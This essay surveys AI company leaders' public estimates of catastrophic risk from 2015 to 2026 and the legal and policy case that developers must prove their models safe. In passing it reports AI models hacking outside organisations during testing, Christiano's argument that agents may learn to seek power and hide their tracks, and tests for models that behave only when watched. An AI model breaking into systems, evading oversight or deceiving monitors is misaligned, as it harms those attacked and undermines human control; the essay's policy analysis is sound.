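# AI Developers' Own Estimates of Catastrophic Risk and the Burden of Proving Safety

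## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Several leaders of the main AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and a few have estimated the probability as a percentage. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence calling for the reduction of that risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some advocates of regulation use statements like these to argue roughly as follows. The builders themselves think there is a real chance of disaster on an enormous scale. Anyone who wants to expose the rest of the world to such a chance should first show that the danger is acceptably small. So the companies should have to show that their technology is safe before they go any further, and stop if they can't.

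By the end of 2026 some of the companies had accepted much of this argument. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They want progress past each successive level of capability to "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, thought this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A company that announces such a principle still judges whether its own demonstration is good enough, and the advocates want somebody else to judge that. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders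 are telling us plainly*, wrote that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's essay with no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Who is speaking, and about what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The argument mostly doesn't apply to the thousands of other firms that build products on these models or train small models for narrow tasks.

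Catastrophe means harm on the scale of a civilisation, from mass death to human extinction. Speakers use the word for different things within that range, which makes their risk estimates hard to compare. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) broadly sorts the scenarios into those in which an AI system comes to control people and those in which a rogue state or criminal group uses AI to do the damage, for example by creating and spreading a lethal disease.

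Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. An AI system can misbehave without this happening. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face. Incidents like these would amount to loss of control only if the developers could no longer correct the models or switch them off, but they are evidence of how that might happen.

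P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Amodei's 10 to 25% is among the best-known figures. A p(doom) means little unless the speaker specifies which outcome counts as doom, by what date, and whether the figure assumes that people try hard to prevent it.

### The burden of proof and the default

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties, and both are necessary to the argument about AI. Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a guide for judges, takes the distinction from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the obligation to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

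One party often carries both burdens, but they can be split. *Key Points*, a summary of American evidence law, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must first produce evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the act was not self-defence. A rule for AI could follow the same pattern. Critics or government evaluators would have to produce some evidence that a kind of model is dangerous, and the developer would then have to persuade a regulator that its own model is safe enough.

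New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes a definition from Black's Law Dictionary that fits AI well: the burden determines who loses when there is no evidence, or "when the answer is simply too difficult to find". The default is what happens in that case. Every rule about releasing AI models has a default, even if its drafters never considered it, because a model must be either in use or not in use while people wait for better evidence.

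In a hypothetical case, a developer asks outside testers whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model does about as well as a specialist on written questions. In a laboratory trial, novices with the model's help do no better than novices without it, but the trial has only thirty participants and could easily miss a real difference. The testers also suspect that the model recognised some of the questions as a test. They report that they cannot tell whether it could help a novice. If the rule is that a developer may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, this report allows the release, but if somebody must first show that the model is safe, the same report means the developer must hold it back.

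A default of release will let through some dangerous models that nobody managed to catch, while a default of halting will keep back some harmless and useful models whose makers couldn't prove they were safe. Since hard questions about new AI models so often have no clear answer, the default will probably decide more cases than the tests do.

A default also has to apply at a particular step, and product release may be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a developer's own staff could misuse a powerful model, that the model could cause harm during internal use, and that storing it creates a risk of theft. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, therefore wants evaluation to start earlier and a model's capabilities to be forecast before training. On this view, the rule "show safety before you go on" has to cover training and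 internal use as well.

OpenAI has taken some steps towards this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, holds that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The Chinese business reporter 卜淑情 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the safety argument, and the team has to answer it. The argument then goes to a group of senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert by its deadline, training pauses automatically, which is a default of halting in the strict sense. OpenAI made this rule for itself, however, and the people who hold the vetoes work for OpenAI.

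### Affirmative safety and the safety case

Affirmative safety is the requirement that a developer show its risks are below a set level before it proceeds. The term comes from *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, 2024). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might use a safety case to meet an affirmative safety requirement, but it can also write one that nobody demanded, as OpenAI now proposes to do.

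Wasil and colleagues divide the work between regulator and developer. The regulator lists categories of risk and sets an acceptable threshold for each one, and the developer has to show that its activities stay below every threshold. They offer some figures purely as illustrations:

| Risk category | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| Widespread loss of control; AI-enabled biological weapons; cyberattacks or other threats to national security | 1 in 100,000 |
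| Misinformation that threatens democratic institutions; widespread increases in discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Unprecedented concentration of power; sudden economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

The figures lack a unit. The threshold of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control could mean per year, per model, or for all time, and a working rule would have to specify which. The American nuclear standard that the paper cites as a model, by contrast, requires reactor designs to keep expected core damage below once in 10,000 years. Amodei's 10 to 25% is 10,000 to 25,000 times the illustrative threshold for loss of control. The comparison is loose, because his figure covers civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI in general and the threshold applies to one developer's activities, but no choice of unit seems likely to close a gap that wide.

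The paper's opening pages cite much of the material that the argument from the developers' own words relies on: the 2023 extinction statement, Altman's remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us", Amodei's percentage, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Wasil and colleagues use this material to establish that serious people, including the builders, recognise the hazard. They then turn to nuclear power, aviation and other industries where the maker already has to show that risks are acceptably low. They never say that the companies owe this proof *because* their leaders made the statements, and they don't use Amodei's figure to set the thresholds. If every developer had kept quiet, the paper would need other evidence that the hazard is real, but the rest of the proposal could stay the same.

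Wasil and colleagues sort the technical evidence a developer would submit by whether it comes from the model's outputs, its internal workings, or the process that produced it. One way to collect evidence from outputs is a "sandwiching" experiment, in which a novice trains the model on a task by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model learned to do the task correctly or only to produce answers that look right to a novice. But a deceptive model could behave perfectly while people are watching, so the paper also describes a test of the developer's tools for examining a model's internal workings. Testers train some models to follow instructions and others to follow them only when monitored, with all of them giving identical outputs on a chosen set of inputs. The developer then has to pick out the deceptive models by looking inside them. Evidence about the training process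 would ideally take the form of mathematical guarantees. Regulators would also look at the developer's information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

According to the paper, little of this existed in 2024. It reports no known case in which research on the detailed internal mechanisms of models had produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Two years later, OpenAI still calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

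### The 2023 debate about proof

This shortage of methods was already the main point of contention when the idea came up on internet forums a year before the paper. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) was responding to some people who test AI models, who talked as though a company could release a model if independent testers had found nothing wrong with it. Akash wanted companies to produce evidence of safety instead, and a government body to review it, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs. He had a high standard in mind, something like "beyond a reasonable doubt".

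One commenter, Greg Colbourn, wanted to go further and require perfect alignment, with no failures, from any model that could grow into a superintelligence. Others agreed with the principle but thought aviation was a better comparison than the FDA, which has a reputation for keeping safe and effective medicines off the market. The sharpest critic argued that the rule, read literally, is a ban, because nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like and so no developer could supply one. If regulators read the rule loosely, the same critic expected that companies would have to either file a six-thousand-page document that only large firms could afford to write, or prove something narrow and largely unrelated to catastrophe, such as that a model never utters a slur.

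Akash answered that demanding strong evidence is different from demanding a ban, and another participant proposed "burden of evidence" as a better name, since conclusive proof was never possible. These replies address the literal reading of the objection but don't fully answer it, because a standard that no existing method can meet still stops development until one can. Akash more or less accepted this when he wrote that until companies can show safety, "we should err on the side of caution". Advocates of a very high standard should probably say openly that they are asking for a halt of unknown length. The objection is much weaker against a lower standard, though someone then has to defend the remaining risk.

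The worry about large firms has persisted. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power and might do more harm than good. In late 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals for legislation. VandeHei and Allen report that he called them "regulatory capture", rules with fixed costs that only big companies can absorb.

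In a related forum exchange, one participant objected that saying "AI is dangerous, so its inventors must prove it safe" assumes the very thing in dispute, and that applying the same rule to every earlier technology would have stifled much innovation. The reply proposed splitting the burden. Outsiders must first show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and the manufacturer must then show that its particular system is safe in practice. This is the same pattern as in self-defence. If the people who build AI say that it might kill everyone, the advocates can claim that the party with the most reason to deny the danger has already met the outsiders' part of the burden.

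### Four questions

Whether the warnings can serve that purpose depends on what the estimates mean. A percentage might be the probability of catastrophe all things considered, or the probability if companies carry on carelessly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

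The argument also depends on whether the developers are sincere. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes analysts and former government evaluators who think the two companies are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A warning issued for those reasons would be poor evidence of danger, even if the danger were real.

Developers see unreleased models and internal test results that nobody else sees, but it isn't obvious how much this helps them forecast an event that has never happened.

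The remaining question is what developers must do, given these estimates. Amodei takes the risks seriously but regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. He asks instead for mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on speed. Someone who accepted his estimate could still demand much more, including a halt until the developer has shown that its system is safe.

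## What AI leaders have said, 2015 to 2026

Warnings from the people who build AI come in three kinds. Some are official company positions, stated in a company post or a reply to the press. Some are the personal opinions of executives or researchers, which their employers may not share. Others are employees' accounts of what colleagues say in private, which rest on one person's word. Much of the strongest language comes from individuals who said explicitly that they spoke for themselves, so quoting them doesn't show their company's position.

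### 2015 to 2025

Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a startup investor, and did not yet run an AI company when he wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015). In it, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. The machine he had in mind would pursue some goal of its own and wipe people out because it needed resources they were using, with no more ill will than people have towards bacteria when they wash their hands. He wrote that surviving the arrival of such a machine "may not be possible". He gave no probability, and he found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether the machine was ten years away or a hundred.

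*Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, an online repost of the text, notes that the original came out before OpenAI was founded. Altman therefore had no AI model to promote at the time, though he helped found the company later that year.

On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google earlier that month. The Center checked each signature by email or personal contact, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

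According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the text is short because people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and the Center wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts shared that concern. The single sentence gives no date and places no duty on anyone. It also gives no probability, so a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as easily as one who put it at 50%. The signatories are individuals, so although a chief executive's signature comes close to a company position, it doesn't commit the company to anything.

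The next prominent warning came from Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticising company priorities he had seen for himself, and he gave no numerical estimate of the danger. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counts about six million views for Leike's post.

In 2025 the two best-known chief executives emphasised different things. Amodei told Axios that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a remark recalled in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Altman, in a blog post that June, predicted that superintelligence was close and focused on how it would change the 2030s. *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) summarises the post as predicting that whole classes of jobs would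 disappear and that AI would become much cheaper once robots could build the infrastructure it runs on. Altman didn't withdraw his 2015 statement that this technology was the greatest threat to human existence, but Jackson's summary gives little hint that he had ever held that view.

### Amodei's essay of January 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on his personal website in January 2026, while running Anthropic. The essay described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in which humanity would receive enormous power without knowing whether its institutions were mature enough to use it (Amodei, 2026).

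Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Amodei's essay at length. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He thinks a competent security official would call this perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century. Biology worries him most, because AI could help unskilled and disturbed people kill on a scale that used to require expertise, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

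He also counts AI companies among the dangers, which he admits is "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. He wants much closer scrutiny of how they are run, because they control huge datacentres and could try to brainwash their daily users, who can number in the hundreds of millions. He adds that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to put any restraints on it. This passage probably helps the advocates more than the frightening scenarios do, because it gives an insider's reason not to let companies judge their own safety.

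In his January 2026 essay, Amodei also warns against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He argues that some of the least sensible voices came to dominate the debate in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He considers the danger grave, but he thinks the case for drastic action is unproven and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

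### The days before the resignation

Altman still sounded calm in late August. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, reports that he admitted overestimating how fast AI would change the economy. His two main worries were that people might lose control of very capable systems and that, in trying to prevent this, they might let power concentrate in a few hands. He thought developers would learn more about safety by releasing products, reporting incidents and correcting mistakes than by trying to foresee everything in the laboratory.

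OpenAI's leaders sounded different a fortnight later, when the company published an account of its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported on 8 September that OpenAI's AI agents were doing three days of work for every one that its human researchers did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown. The figure for agents' work was official, but Pachocki was expressing a personal hope that did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

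During the same days, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was "speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. That phrase is Axios' summary of several people's remarks, so it is weak evidence for any one person's exact view.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and announced it in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent almost all of the previous three years at OpenAI and, according to paddo, had moved to Anthropic only that July.

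The researcher who quit Anthropic wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, but didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should be making that decision alone. In one post, he suggested that a remedy might involve "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

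All of that was his own judgement of two employers he knew. In another post, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red on AI’s potential* (2026), Coxon wrote that those who build AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the ...". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. Many executives and senior researchers, whom he did not name, "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", he wrote, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

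By the next morning two of his former colleagues had answered in public. Evan Hubinger led Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and added that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was doing what it could, but he admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to get one.

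The percentage in Hubinger's post is his estimate alone. When he writes that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, he is reporting on his colleagues, though he doesn't say how many share the belief or how strongly. The lack of a plan is a matter of fact about his own field, and few people are better placed to know it. That admission is stronger support than the percentage for the argument that Anthropic should have to show its technology is safe, because it concerns what the company is able to show.

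Samuel Marks led Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check themselves. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," he added. Marks was generalising from his own experience and gave no figures.

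The two replies strongly support Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe, since both men publicly endorsed it while still working there. They offer less support for his claim that executives tone down their language for the press, which neither man addressed in these posts.

Anthropic's official reply was much milder. Paddo reports that the company told CBS it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and that OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Anthropic's statement is compatible with Hubinger's, because the company could have the strongest safeguards of any developer and still have no plan for superintelligence.

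An Associated Press story carried by ABC News attributed the warnings to "two former Anthropic safety researchers". If this refers to Coxon and Hubinger, it describes both incorrectly. Coxon had worked on pretraining, and Hall (2026) confirms in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the colleague who agreed with him was still at the company.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

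On 9 September Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research before leaving the company, joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, so the two men did not form their worries independently.

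In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One of his two reasons was that developers might soon automate AI research completely. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to do so within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Each improvement in training would then produce more and better automated researchers, who could find the next improvement sooner. If that loop is strong enough, six months of it might bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

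His second reason was that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results, which might teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide their tracks, because doing so tends to earn more reward. Christiano thought recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. He expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better alignment, after which "most people could die". In a footnote, he put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

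Christiano did not think that the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His formal role in overseeing OpenAI gives his opinion more weight than an ordinary employee's, but he published it as a personal statement and the board did not adopt it. He also drew a different conclusion from Coxon's, joining because he thought a developer that rose to the occasion could do a lot to reduce the danger.

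### The calls for a slowdown

Two days later, Bloomberg reported remarks that Altman had made to his staff. According to Slashdot's summary, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), he said OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. He was speaking as chief executive about what the company might do, not just giving a private opinion, but any slowdown would depend on what competitors did.

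Amodei followed on Saturday 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said he had become convinced of this only in the last few months. He was concerned that AI had begun to advance drastically faster that summer and, according to paddo's summary of the essay, that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He also warned, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, that AI agents acting as a swarm could perhaps seize the internet within six to twelve months if companies didn't give safeguards more time. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

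The next day, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They differed over the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concluded from this that the two had never really disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in charge of it.

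Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Musk ran SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and had put the risk as high as 20%. So the heads of three competing frontier developers had spoken well of a slower pace within about a week. In a Fortune interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved.

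By 23 September, Altman and Amodei had urged world leaders to work together on governing AI and warned that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it, Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Such an appeal leaves open what a company owes the public if governments don't act.

### November 2026

On a podcast on 16 November, Christiano said that his estimate of the risk of AI takeover in the coming year had moved closer to 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms for the time being: "I think they should stop that right now." He thought their security was too weak to prevent theft, so if they slowed down later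 for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. He thought that fixing the security would take months at least, and he admitted that few people shared his view.

On 30 November both companies went beyond their leaders' personal remarks. OpenAI published Altman's warning on its website as a company post, which makes it an official position, unlike his earlier remarks. OpenAI also insisted that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei published these commitments on his personal website,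 but they bind Anthropic, at least by its own word.

### Gaps in the record

Altman gave no probability in any of the statements described here, from 2015 to November 2026. Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which contains no number. The percentages are personal estimates by Amodei, Musk, Hubinger and Christiano, and none of the official statements by OpenAI or Anthropic includes one. It would therefore be wrong to write that Anthropic puts the risk of extinction at 10%, although its head of alignment science puts it higher. The leaders of Meta who did not sign the 2023 statement may have disagreed with it, been cautious or lacked interest.

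The evidence about private opinion is thin for different reasons. Axios journalists wrote that they had spoken for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". That supports Coxon, but these sources are anonymous too. The people who replied to him in public were also unlikely to be a fair sample, because an employee who thought the danger was small had little to gain by saying so to an audience of a hundred million.

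The milder statements are also hard to interpret. Altman's June 2025 post and August 2026 interview both fit Coxon's claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the public and keep their fears for private conversation. But the leaders may instead have become more worried over time. Amodei dated his change of mind to the preceding months, and Christiano attributed his concern partly to the recent speed of progress. Both explanations predict mild language before September and alarm afterwards, so more public statements won't do much to show which is right. Emails or meeting notes from before the summer of 2026 would be better evidence, because they would show whether the leaders were already frightened when they sounded calm in public.

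## What the percentages refer to

News reports tend to list the insiders' percentages together, although they refer to different things. Axios, for example, followed Hubinger's figure of over 10% with Hinton's 10 to 20%, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. Some of the four men were talking about human extinction and others about something vaguer. One gave a deadline of ten years and others gave none, and most left out conditions that could change the number substantially. Anyone who wants to base a legal duty on one of these figures first has to find out what it measures.

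### Five questions to put to an estimate

1. Which event does it describe? Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. People might lose control of AI and survive, so the same person can consistently give a high number for loss of control and a low one for extinction.
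2. By when? The chance that something happens by 2100 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2036.
3. On what condition? A forecaster may mean the chance of disaster if somebody builds superintelligence, or the chance of disaster whether or not anybody does.
4. Through which causes? AI systems might act against their makers' wishes, or people might use obedient ones to make weapons. Someone who counts only the first danger will give a lower figure than an equally worried person who counts both.
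5. What does the forecaster expect society to do about it? This is really another condition, but it deserves its own question because the people who hear the warning help to decide the answer.

### Amodei's figures

Journalists have attached Amodei's numbers to several different events. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports his answer when he was asked at a Fortune conference in Utah in July 2023 whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He had just sorted the dangers of AI into three groups by how soon they would arrive: first bias and misinformation, then misuse of models that are good at science, and eventually systems too autonomous to control. He didn't specify which of these he meant by "this", but the last seems most likely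 because the conversation had begun with a question about existential risk.

By 2025 Amodei's range had become 10 to 25%. Axios cited it that year as his p(doom), which it described as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". In June 2026 Bloomberg's Emily Chang presented the same range to him as the chance of "civilizational collapse", according to the transcript of her documentary *Inside Anthropic* (2026). Amodei did not dispute the number or her term for the event. When she pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing, he agreed that "25% is too high" and said that Anthropic was trying to make it much lower.

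He also told Chang that he thought the probability came from the technology itself and from the many countries and companies able to build it. The figure therefore describes the combined risk from everyone's AI development, not a 25% chance that Anthropic's own products will end civilisation. According to a summary of the longer interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he argued that Anthropic's actions lower this risk more than they raise it.

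Amodei's best-known remark, that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", comes from an Axios event in September 2025. Accounts of the question he was answering differ. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reports that Jim VandeHei asked for his p(doom), which it defines as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' post of the video clip, reproduced in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, says VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Amodei said he hated the term p(doom), then answered in his own words, which don't mention extinction.

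Other outlets gave the 25% a meaning that he had not specified. Windows Central's headline links the figure to job losses and security risks. In *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, TechRadar takes him to mean threats to the systems society depends on, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes.

Alongside the 25% figure, Amodei gave a "75% chance that things go really, really well", and the two sum to 100%. Taken literally, they leave no room for a merely disappointing future, so the 25% has to include every outcome short of a very good one, such as a dictatorship that runs on AI surveillance or an economy with no work for most people. His January 2026 essay covers a similar range of dangers, which the website Stellar Moments lists as AI systems with goals of their own, weapons, the seizure of power, economic disruption, and the knock-on effects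 of very fast change. He may also have been speaking loosely on stage and not have thought about the middle cases. On either reading, it would be wrong to quote the 25% as his probability of human extinction, because extinction is probably only part of what he had in mind and he didn't say how large a part.

### The estimates side by side

Figures from other people have the same problem. Axios reports Hinton's 10 to 20% as a chance of extinction, with no date. JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026) reports it as a chance of catastrophe within 30 years, and describes it as a revision of his earlier figure of roughly 50% for AI "taking over". But the two figures may be compatible, because someone could think that a takeover is 50% likely and that most takeovers would leave people alive.

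Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated the risk from AI at a summit on 23 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports his estimate as a one in three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports it as a 33% chance that human civilisation is destroyed, which some people could survive.

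The table puts the five questions to each of the estimates. A dash means that the speaker's reported words give no answer.

| Speaker and figure | Event | By when | Condition | Causes | Response from society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: 10% or 20% | "this will go wrong" | — | — | — | Says developers must prevent it |
| Amodei, 2025 and 2026: 10 to 25% | Extinction (Axios) or collapse of civilisation (Chang) | — | — | The technology, and the number of countries and companies | Hopes to lower the figure |
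| Amodei, September 2025: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | — | — | Outlets disagree | — |
| Musk: as high as 20% | AI destroys the world | — | — | — | — |
| Hinton: 10 to 20% | Extinction (Axios) or catastrophe (JLW Newsletter) | 30 years, in one report | — | — | — |
| Pichai: "pretty high" | "p(doom) scenarios" | — | — | — | People rally as the risk grows |
| Hubinger: over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | — | AI that improves itself | — |
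| Turner: one in three | AI kills humanity, or destroys civilisation | Ten years | — | AI that nobody told to do it | "It depends on what we do next" |
| LeCun: no number | Doom, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | — | — | — | — |

No row in the table is complete. Hubinger's and Turner's come closest, and the rows for the most famous people have the most gaps. The numbers also differ in kind. Musk's 20% is an upper bound, since Axios reports that he has put the risk "as high as" that, while Hubinger's 10% is a lower bound, so Musk's actual estimate could well be lower than Hubinger's.

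Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess and says instead that the risk from AI is "a lot less" than the risk of nuclear holocaust. How small a risk that implies depends on how likely one thinks nuclear holocaust is. If the chance is 1% a year, the chance over ten years is nearly 10%, and a risk "a lot less" than that might still be 1 or 2%. Someone who thinks nuclear holocaust is a one-in-a-million event will take LeCun to be dismissing the danger entirely. He probably does mean to dismiss it, but the comparison doesn't commit him to a particular figure.

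### From decades to years

The usual way to compare estimates that cover different periods is to convert each one to a yearly risk. If the yearly risk r is constant, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − r)¹⁰. For Hubinger's 10%, this equals 0.9, so r is about 1.05%. Because he said "over 10%", this is again a floor.

Turner's one in three over ten years comes to about 4% a year. Hinton's 10 to 20%, if it covers 30 years, comes to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. That is a lower yearly risk than Hubinger's 1%, although Hinton's figure looks at least as alarming in a newspaper list. Over the same 30 years, Hubinger's yearly risk would add up to about 27%.

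But the risk is almost certainly not constant. The radio station Gaydio quotes Hubinger as writing that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. On that view, hardly any of the danger falls in the current year. If nearly all of it fell in the second half of the decade, the same 10% would mean almost no risk for five years and then about 2% a year. The risk might also drop sharply later if somebody builds superintelligence and it turns out to be safe.

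Christiano's September 2026 figures, 4% over one year and 15% over three, also imply that the yearly risk is not constant. A steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% requires an average of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years. A yearly average is useful for comparison with safety rules that set yearly limits, but it may not match the forecaster's estimate for next year.

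### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by a certain date, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Superintelligence then contributes 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, to the chance of catastrophe by that date. Weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe by helping someone spread a lethal disease. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance of this if nobody builds superintelligence. That adds 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%, for a total of 11%.

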